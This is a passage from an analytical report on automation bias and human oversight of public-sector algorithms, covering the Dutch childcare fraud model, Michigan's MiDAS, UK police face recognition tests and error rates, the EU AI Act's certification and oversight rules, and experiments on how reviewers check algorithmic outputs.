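Much of the harm in both the Netherlands and Michigan came from placing the burden of proof on claimants. When an agency treats silence as evidence against a claimant, a weak flag can lead to a decision against them even if nobody believes the flag is right. In the Dutch childcare sample, about half the people asked for evidence after the model selected their claim did not fully respond. Some may have had something to hide, but others may have lost a receipt or not understood the letter. A reviewer can't tell from an empty file which reason applies, and the rules allowed the reviewer to cut the benefit anyway.

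Hiding the reasons made the burden on parents heavier. A parent who doesn't know which part of a claim looks wrong can't easily correct it, and may send the wrong documents. Toeslagen also didn't tell its reviewers the score or which fact needed checking. Hiding the score could still be worthwhile if reviewers were told which fact to check.

Workload is a less straightforward explanation. Toeslagen matched the number of selected claims to the staff available, so the model did not overload its reviewers, though they still sent few reminders. The need for staff also limited how many people the model could affect. Once MiDAS could decide alone, the Michigan agency could accuse more people without adding staff. The Dutch model sent reviewers roughly 14,000 claims a year, while MiDAS produced around 30,000 fraud findings a year in a state with far fewer people than the Netherlands.

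The agencies had financial and political reasons to find fraud. Dutch politicians were demanding tougher action on fraud when Toeslagen built its model, and Toeslagen evaluated the model partly by how much money its checks brought in. Michigan's penalties went into a fund that helped pay for the agency. An agency that measures success by the money it recovers will count a wrongful debt as a success until someone successfully appeals. Only 334 of the nearly 93,000 claims the Dutch model selected led to a court appeal.

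## Government laboratory tests of British police face recognition

British police face recognition has had closer technical scrutiny than Toeslagen's model, which ran for more than six years before anyone properly examined whom it was selecting. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the government-owned institute responsible for Britain's measurement standards, has tested several of the algorithms and published their error rates by ethnicity, sex and age. Its reports are validation studies that carry no certificate or conformity mark, but police and ministers have cited them as evidence that the technology is fair.

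### How the software finds a match

Police use live face recognition to check passing faces against a watchlist. They also use retrospective search to look through the custody photographs in the Police National Database for faces similar to a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, forces across the UK use retrospective search, and 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition in March 2026.

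The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a possible match if the score reaches the match threshold. With a higher threshold, the software reports fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

For a live system, the false positive rate is the share of passers-by not on the watchlist who set off an alert. If 60,000 such people pass a camera and the rate is 1 in 6,000, the system produces 10 false alerts. If it also correctly identifies 18 people on the list, 10 of its 28 alerts are wrong, but if it identifies only two, 10 of 12 are wrong. As with rare benefit fraud, most alerts can be wrong even when the false positive rate is very low.

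For a retrospective search, the rate is the share of searches that return somebody when the person searched for is not in the database. With no threshold it is 100%, because the software always lists the most similar faces, even if the resemblance is weak.

### The 2023 tests

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the National Physical Laboratory's (NPL) tests of NeoFace V4, the NEC algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. In summer 2022, about 400 recruits, mostly actors and police cadets, walked past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL then used the software to compare the recorded video with 178,000 custody photographs of other people, and separately tested whether it could find the recruits when they were on the watchlist.

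| Match threshold | Recruits on the list recognised | False positive rate | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Police watchlists hold far fewer than 178,000 photographs, so false alerts on the street should be rarer. In NPL's headline result, which used a threshold of 0.60 and adjusted face detection settings, the software recognised 89% of recruits on the watchlist and gave a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 other passers-by, assuming a watchlist of 10,000 photographs.

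Women and men were about equally likely to be falsely matched. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 87% of women and 90% of men. It recognised Black women least often, at 83%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

NPL concluded that the system was "equitable" across ethnicity and sex at 0.60, and recommended that police use that threshold or a higher one. The evidence for this is limited, because only seven people had a false match at 0.60 with the adjusted settings. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was White, although White recruits made up 45% of the sample. If ethnicity made no difference, there would be about a 2% chance that none of the seven was White. That figure overstates the evidence of a difference because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and NPL's own analysis found no significant imbalance. But seven people are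 far too few to rule one out. Under one of NPL's criteria, as set out in its later report, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a test with few errors is more likely to produce a favourable verdict.

For retrospective search, the software ranked the right person first every time. The two forces' summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, therefore reported "no demographic performance variation" for this use. That is correct for suspects whose photograph is in the database. When recruits' photographs were not in the database, the software still gave strangers scores of 0.56 or above in searches for 11 Black recruits, four Asian recruits and two White recruits.

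An investigator can also infer little about a particular result from a perfect score of this kind. If police search for 100 suspects and only 40 have a photograph in the database, software with no threshold will put an innocent person at the top of the list in the other 60 searches, even if it never fails with those 40.

The tests gave outsiders some reason to be reassured. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) welcomed them as an answer to calls for independent scrutiny, but still called for more oversight. Police have cited other reviews for similar reassurance. Computer Weekly quotes a South Wales Police statement that an audit by the data protection regulator gave the force "independent assurance" that it complied with data protection law. The statement then said that the force had had no false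 alerts for several years, which is a separate matter from data protection.

### The algorithm behind the national database

The Police National Database uses another company's algorithm, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office made public in December 2025, tested this algorithm on photographs of the same recruits. With no threshold, the algorithm was almost as good as NeoFace at finding people who were in the database, putting the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It did worse than NeoFace on false positives.

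| Match threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the database found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False positive rate, everyone** | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
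| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match about 100 times as often as searches for White women who were not in it. The risk falls on the person returned, who may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture.

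Error rates in real use could be higher. The test searched about 180,000 photographs, while the real database holds more than 19 million, and each additional photograph is another chance of a false match. If the error rate rose in proportion to the number of photographs, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20%. The real figure could be quite different, because the database has a different mix of faces and probably includes many people more than once.

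### What the police knew

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

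That fall makes it hard to believe that police were losing mainly good leads. In NPL's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches. So either most of the results that disappeared were false, or the pictures police search with are so much worse than the test photographs that true matches often get low scores. If the second explanation is right, the laboratory's accuracy figures don't describe real searches very well. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to say which threshold the system was using, so outsiders could not work out which part of NPL's table applied.

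Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, and NPL delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a government answer to a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, found out more than a year after the police did. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

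The police chiefs went back to the lower threshold because they wanted the leads. This was not overtrust, since they had an accurate test of the right algorithm and knew its results. Essex Police, by contrast, paused deployments of its live system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The Home Office defended the national system in *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, which says policing is confident that its training and procedures protect the public from the bias. NPL's evaluation expressly excluded operators' checks, so its results could not support that confidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, quoted by DIGIT, said the absence of known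 harm was "more by luck than design".

### One algorithm at one threshold

Both sets of tests can be right, because they describe different software. Anyone who took the 2023 report to mean that police face recognition is fair would have been badly wrong about the national database. NPL also warns that similarity scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so a threshold of 0.70 on the Cognitec system is not necessarily stricter than 0.60 on NeoFace. An official who remembered 0.60 as the safe setting and applied it to the national database would have chosen a threshold below the lowest in NPL's table. Even at that lowest threshold, a third of searches for people not in the database returned somebody.

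A test result at one threshold can't be assumed to hold at a lower one. NeoFace falsely matched six recruits at 0.60 and 33 at 0.56, two-thirds of them Black. A force could lower the threshold in its settings and still truthfully say that NPL had tested its algorithm.

Picture quality also limits how far the test results apply to police searches. When a test photograph was blurred or the person's eyes were shut, the photographer generally took another. Mansfield acknowledged that face recognition might not perform as well on poorer images. Officers searching with CCTV stills often have no second picture, and a 2026 police inspection found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces.

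There is no direct evidence that officers applied the NeoFace results to the national database, but the public descriptions of those results were so short that officers could make this mistake. The phrase "no demographic performance variation" omits the algorithm, the quality of the photographs and the fact that the finding covers only people in the database.

### How well officers check the matches

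The best-known evidence on the human check predates these tests. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the Metropolitan Police's live trials in London for their 2019 report. They were able to assess 42 of the software's alerts. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible, but lost four of the 26 people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were wrong matches and eight were right.

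Officers therefore did some checking, but not enough. Even if all 16 rejected alerts were wrong and the four lost people were correct matches, officers accepted 14 of 30 wrong alerts, or 47%. Stopping someone is also a way of checking, since officers can then ask who they are, but it burdens the person stopped. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the Met's cameras wrongly identified, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity.

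These officers were using an earlier version of NeoFace, years before NPL published its results, so the tests can't explain why they accepted so many wrong alerts. Live alerts in London have since become much more reliable. According to POST, 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, at a threshold of 0.60, so an officer who accepted every one would have been right 99.5% of the time. If NPL's endorsement made Met officers readier to accept a live alert, that could well be an improvement. The same readiness to accept matches from a database search could put innocent people under investigation.

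Evidence on how well officers check the results of database searches is mixed. Scottish police ran 4,006 retrospective searches in 2023–24 and got a match or lead from only 81, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If those searches returned possible matches at anywhere near the 56% rate in the police chiefs' documents, officers must have discarded nearly all of them. The task is difficult because the software picks out the innocent people who look most like the suspect.

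After the bias became public, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use retrospective search. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings, published in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence to follow up, not evidence. Some acted without making enough other enquiries, and in a few cases officers "relied too heavily" on the results and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

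This is good evidence that over-reliance happens, but it does not show how common it is or what caused it. Investigators who mistake a match for evidence may lack training. They may also feel pressure to use the tool, since the same inspectorate urged forces in 2025 to run a search before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a face-comparison company's account of the inspection, reports that forces ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That share is well above the 14% under the stricter threshold, which suggests that police had not returned to that threshold, although the two figures may cover different sets of searches.

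The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned to introduce it in 2026. It says the algorithm has no statistically significant bias, and has again said that trained operators, not the software, will make the decisions. On 4 November 2026 it announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

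No published study appears to have measured how carefully officers check matches before and after NPL's results came out. The inspection took place after the December 2025 publication and had no earlier measurement for comparison. Police records from autumn 2024 might partly substitute for one, because the threshold was raised and then lowered again within weeks. If operators rejected about the same share of results at both settings, they were probably relying heavily on the software.

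## The European Union's AI Act

The British police software that the National Physical Laboratory tested carries no certificate. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, makers of face recognition for the police, and of many systems for benefits offices and courts, will have to put a CE mark on their products, as makers of toys and medical devices do. They must also help the people who oversee these systems stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

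These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Nobody has been able to study how officials respond to the mark, so claims about its effect on them are predictions.

### How a system gets its mark

The strict rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products that already need an outside safety check, such as certain medical devices. Most government systems qualify under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes face recognition in crowds, access to public benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

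The European Commission's *Essential Services* describes the benefits category as AI that helps determine whether authorities grant, deny, reduce or reclaim a benefit. It excludes software that only chooses which office or caseworker will handle an application. A model like Toeslagen's would probably count, although an agency could argue that the model only picked claims for staff to check and never judged eligibility. For policing, the Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives domestic violence risk assessment as an example, which fits what VioGén does.

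A system must also meet the Act's legal definition of AI. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a European system like Robodebt would probably need no certificate. It is less clear whether a statistical points scale counts as AI.

The Act also lets a provider (whoever develops a system and puts its name on it) decide that a system on the list is not high-risk because it has no real influence on decisions. No regulator has to approve this in advance, though the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that an official may over-rely on a tool that was only meant to support a human decision. The exemption matters less for risk scores, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

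The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, write instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum figure. After a conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, adds the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. Public authorities must also register their use of the system. Entries for police and migration systems go into a section that the public cannot see.

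### Who checks the system

Providers assess most public-sector systems themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the routes.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| AI that assesses eligibility for benefits | The provider |
| AI that assesses the risk of domestic violence | The provider |
| AI that helps a judge apply the law to a case | The provider |
| Police face recognition, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a public regulator, as the provider chooses |
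| Police face recognition, if standards are missing or only partly applied | A public regulator |

For biometric systems used outside policing, migration and the EU's own institutions, the external assessor is a "notified body", usually a private company approved by a national authority. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have criticised this arrangement because these companies have contracts with the providers they assess. Police systems avoid this problem because the regulator that enforces the Act assesses them.

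Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of a self-assessment, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the software. The provider checks that its quality management system follows the Act, examines its technical records against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the AI system as those records describe.

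The provider can also be the authority that uses the system. Jacobs and colleagues define a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A benefits office that builds its own model, as Toeslagen did, would therefore also certify it, and might test it against the office's own flawed decisions.

A self-assessed system carries the same CE mark as one checked by an outside assessor. The only visible difference is the outside assessor's identification number, which follows the mark on systems they have checked. An official who didn't know this wouldn't notice that the number was missing. In the certification experiments, lay users gave self-certification almost no weight, but only because the researchers had told them who issued the certificate.

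A system can also keep its mark after the conditions it was tested under have changed. A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes that it planned and documented in the first assessment. If a face recognition company had documented a range of match thresholds, a police force could probably move from one end of the range to the other under the same certificate, even if that produced several times as many false matches, as it did in the NPL's test of NeoFace.

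The European Commission can extend outside assessment to benefits, policing and court systems without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

### Missing standards and a long transition

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise.

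The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on how AI providers manage quality, that month. The others, including those on accuracy and human oversight, were still in development.

For a benefits system, a finished standard will make self-assessment easier to defend but will not change who does it. For police face recognition, a regulator has to assess the system until the standards are complete, after which a provider that follows them fully can choose to assess itself. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of the technology for which the Act currently requires the most.

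If a provider puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only after its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the amended rules, this exception covers a type of system, including copies sold later. An agency could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 without a certificate. For more than two years, some officials may use both marked and unmarked systems and, like the participants in the MyJob experiments, trust the unmarked ones less.

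### What overseers must be able to do

The duty to design for human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which the Omnibus left unchanged. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output;
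- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 refers to overseers' ability to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". On one plausible reading, this would rule out a system like VioGén, if it counts as AI, unless officers or somebody else involved in the case could lower a risk level. A ministry could reply that overseers need only appropriate powers, and that a rule against lowering the level protects women at risk.

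As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, the Act forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason and allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

The word "separately" matters because a second officer catches more wrong matches when judging independently of the first. In the London trials, officers accepted roughly 47% of wrong alerts. If two officers each accepted wrong matches at that rate, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 22%. If the second officer copied the first officer's decision half the time and judged independently otherwise, the figure would be 34%. Even two officers who never spoke to each other might make the same mistake, because the software picks out strangers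 who look like the suspect. A second check also rejects more correct matches. If each officer independently accepts 90% of them, both accept 81%.

This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are the uses in which a wrong match can lead to an arrest or deportation, so the safeguard's value depends largely on how many countries use the exception.

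### The provider designs, the authority staffs

An authority that uses a system is its "deployer" and, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this assessment has to describe the intended use, the people affected, the human oversight and what will happen if something goes wrong.

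Only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this allocation does not fit the psychological research, which traces the bias to factors such as tiredness, workload, training, accountability and screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the authority using the system controls most of the other factors. For example, a company that puts a warning beside every fraud flag cannot stop a benefits office from doubling each investigator's caseload.

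The provider's instructions could narrow this gap by specifying oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If they required investigators to spend at least ten minutes on each flag, the authority would break the law by allowing only two. But agencies often buy software to save staff time, so a provider has a commercial reason to keep such demands light.

Laux and Ruschemeier would close the gap by interpreting the Act to require that authorities help their staff stay aware of automation bias. They reason that an authority must give overseers the training and support they need, and that the Act treats automation bias as a danger to oversight. This reading is reasonable, but no court has confirmed it. The Commission must now publish guidelines on deployers' duties, which could settle the point before a court does.

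The AI Act originally required organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so organisations now have to "support the development" of this understanding but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Under a separate rule, overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary training.

### Whether officials will misread the mark

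Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in a 2023 article in *Regulation & Governance* that the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. A regulator can reasonably accept a tool's risks because its benefits are large or because it has safeguards, but that does not mean a caseworker should believe its next output. Laux and his colleagues warned that people's trust in public-sector AI might not match how trustworthy the systems are.

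Another fear is that officials will take the CE mark as proof of accuracy. On a fraud detector, the mark would show that the provider had declared its accuracy appropriate, but most of its flags could still be wrong. The mark also requires human oversight, so the provider may have justified the remaining risk partly by assuming that officials would catch errors. Officials who check less because of the mark would weaken a safeguard that the system needed to qualify for it.

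Experiments on certification had mixed results, and none of them used the AI Act's CE mark or working officials, so they are only indirect evidence that the mark would cause overtrust. Front-line officials may never see the mark, because on software it can be digital or appear only in the paperwork. People who have seen it on phone chargers for years may also give it little thought.

Managers, lawyers and courts are more likely to see the certificate, so shielding is probably the greater danger. This is also a prediction, but the Australian government defended Robodebt by citing the Ombudsman's report, which was a weaker endorsement than a certificate.

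Such a defence would not always succeed in court. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it. EU data protection law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an authority whose staff know about automation bias could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still make what legally counts as an automated decision.

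### Whether anyone can enforce awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet its duty to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias just by adding a paragraph to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But they see no easy way to prove that an overseer lacked this awareness, since it is a state of mind.

An investigator who approves a wrong fraud flag after 20 seconds may have trusted the software too much, been tired or misread a document. One decision is not enough to tell which. Researchers usually detect automation bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, which would be slow and expensive to recreate for a court. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on psychologists who examine the working conditions, the information given to overseers and the time spent on each decision.

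It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider says its hiring system is fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may be over-relying on the system or may sensibly see the gap as too small to mean much. The problem is worse in court cases, because there is no independent answer to check a judge's decision against.

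These are strong arguments that a regulator cannot enforce awareness directly. They are weaker against enforcing oversight in general, because a regulator can inspect caseloads, training records and screen designs. A regulator could also require providers to test overseers with the system before it goes into use. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also says that traditional compliance tests do not easily cover human oversight. No regulator has yet tried to enforce the duty, because it has not begun to apply.

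Penalties also differ between providers and public authorities. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, which control many of the causes of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a provider might protect itself by encouraging overseers to reject too many of the system's outputs. The provider risks little by doing this, because the Act mentions over-reliance but not the opposite mistake. It would harm the authority and the people it serves, for example when a suspicious caseworker turns down a benefit that the system had correctly approved.

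### What accuracy figures would add

Supporters of the Act can reply that it gives overseers information about accuracy that they have often lacked. A provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Wisconsin judges got COMPAS scores that nobody had validated in their state, and Michigan's agency discovered how often MiDAS was wrong only after accusing tens of thousands of people. These figures could at least give officials a better initial estimate of how often a system is wrong.

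The Act requires providers to supply these figures to the authority, but the benefit to overseers is still a prediction. The authority may not pass the figures on to front-line staff. For most systems, the figures also come from the provider's own tests, and they may measure the wrong thing.

Two offices with different amounts of fraud could both use the fraud detector described earlier, which flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones.

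| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Claims classified correctly | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 14% |
| 10% | 94% | 64% |

The overall accuracy barely changes, but an investigator in the second office should believe a flag far more readily. Even if the provider also reported the detection rates, each office would still have to estimate how much fraud it has, or follow up its own flags and count how many were right.

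### Federal agencies in the United States

The US federal government relied on agencies to test AI systems and did not require an external mark. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had to test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements. The memorandum covered only federal agencies, so it did not apply to state systems such as MiDAS or to Wisconsin's use of COMPAS.

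This approach gives officials no mark to misread, and an agency that tests a tool on its own cases can learn how often it gets them wrong. Amsterdam discovered the flaws in its welfare model in a similar way. But an agency's internal approval is also an official endorsement, and staff may defer to it as readily as to a CE mark, especially if their own managers chose the tool. An agency that has already paid for a system also has a reason to be lenient. No study has yet compared how carefully officials check AI under the two approaches.

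## Which safeguards for human reviewers work

The AI Act and the American memorandum, like many other laws, rely on human reviewers to catch errors that testing has missed. Green argues that this is a mistake. Researchers have tested several ways of helping reviewers, mostly on members of the public, with mixed results. People made better use of a poor tool once they knew how often it was right, but an instruction to stay sceptical did not help.

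### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Of the 41 policy documents that Green examined, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The counts are a poor guide to how common each approach is, because Green found the documents through recent laws, academic work and news stories. Ten of the 14 that stress discretion concern American risk assessment tools that were already controversial.

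Green criticizes all three approaches. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials with discretion often override a tool when it is right, as most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study did. Policies that call for meaningful input don't define it, though reviewers are generally expected to understand the tool, weigh other evidence and be free to disagree.

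Explaining a tool's output can make reviewers' decisions worse. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance on human oversight, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants based only on written descriptions of patients. Their choices became less accurate when software gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

Green's wider argument has five steps:

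1. Policymakers worry that an algorithm is too inaccurate, biased or rigid to decide alone.
2. They allow it on condition that a person reviews its output.
3. People cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore leaves the original problem largely in place.
5. Policymakers believe that the condition works, so they accept tools they would otherwise have fixed or rejected.

If this is right, a rule that requires a human reviewer can create the same false confidence as a certificate. Such a rule also gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had already admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

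The fifth step has the least support. Green shows that agencies cite human review when defending their tools, but not that they would have dropped the tools without it. An agency that wants to save money may buy the software anyway and mention the reviewer only when critics complain.

### Child welfare workers who caught the errors

The third step is too sweeping. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. Staff who answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect see the tool's score and decide whether to send a social worker. For a time, a fault caused the tool to show them wrong scores.

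*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Call workers were more likely to send someone to visit the family when the displayed score was too low, although some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Sending someone was often a good decision. When social workers visited families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, they accepted more than half for services.

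The county also seems to have made better choices about which reports to investigate after it introduced the tool. The share of investigated reports that neither led to a new case nor joined an open one fell from 63% to 56%. Other changes over the same period could explain part of that fall, and a social worker's decision to open a case does not prove that a child was in danger.

The call workers had a clearer way to check the score than most reviewers do. The fault affected information about the family's earlier contact with child welfare services, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out that staff could look up the correct records themselves. In a 2023 study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were. The radiologists could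 see the images, but a mammogram is much harder to interpret than a list of earlier reports.

Reviewers must also want to correct the tool. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from a biased one. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Institutional oversight and its costs

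Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, an approach he calls institutional oversight. He would ban some uses, including police face recognition. For other uses, an agency would consider how trustworthy the tool is and how much discretion the decision requires. A well-tested tool could make routine, rule-based decisions largely by itself, while an untrustworthy tool should have no part in decisions that require a lot of discretion.

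Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and a tool to work together would first have to show that they can. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does for surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

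This would take time and money, which could be a serious obstacle for a small agency. Delay can also do harm if officials currently make worse decisions than the tool would, as nine in ten judges did in the bail study. Public scrutiny also doesn't guarantee a useful result. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission consulted the public at length about its tool, but judges then ignored the tool.

Improvements seen in the laboratory may not last either, since Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old habits within a few years. An elected body's approval would itself be a powerful official endorsement. An agency could cite it to deflect criticism, as Australian officials did with the Ombudsman's report, unless the elected body was willing to withdraw it.

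### Telling people how often the tool is right

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people rely on an AI more sensibly when they know its accuracy. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

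| AI's accuracy | Final answers when people did not know the accuracy | Final answers when people knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worse than their own guesses | Drop prevented |
| 40% | Slightly worse, but not significantly | No better than their own guesses |
| 60% | Better than their own guesses | Better than their own guesses |

People relied too much on the weaker AIs because they overestimated how good those AIs were. Knowing each AI's accuracy corrected this without discouraging people from relying on the good AI.

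This is encouraging for certificates that state an error rate, but it conflicts with the bail experiment on the *Loomis* warnings, where telling people that predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference. One possible reason is that people can tell from "20%" that they should ignore the AI, but with "low accuracy" they have to guess how much weight to give it. The 20% figure also described the same transcripts that participants were reading, whereas a certificate's figure usually comes from other cases, often in another place.

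Telling reviewers a tool's overall error rate is less useful when the tool is good, because a reviewer who knows that 10% of outputs are wrong still doesn't know which ones. The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence score for each output, which could direct reviewers' attention to the doubtful cases if the scores are accurate.

### Telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a general warning on 131 people in Germany and online. Participants classified 216 images alone and then with advice from a pretend AI in a later session. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end, but accuracy fell in stages to 45% in the middle.

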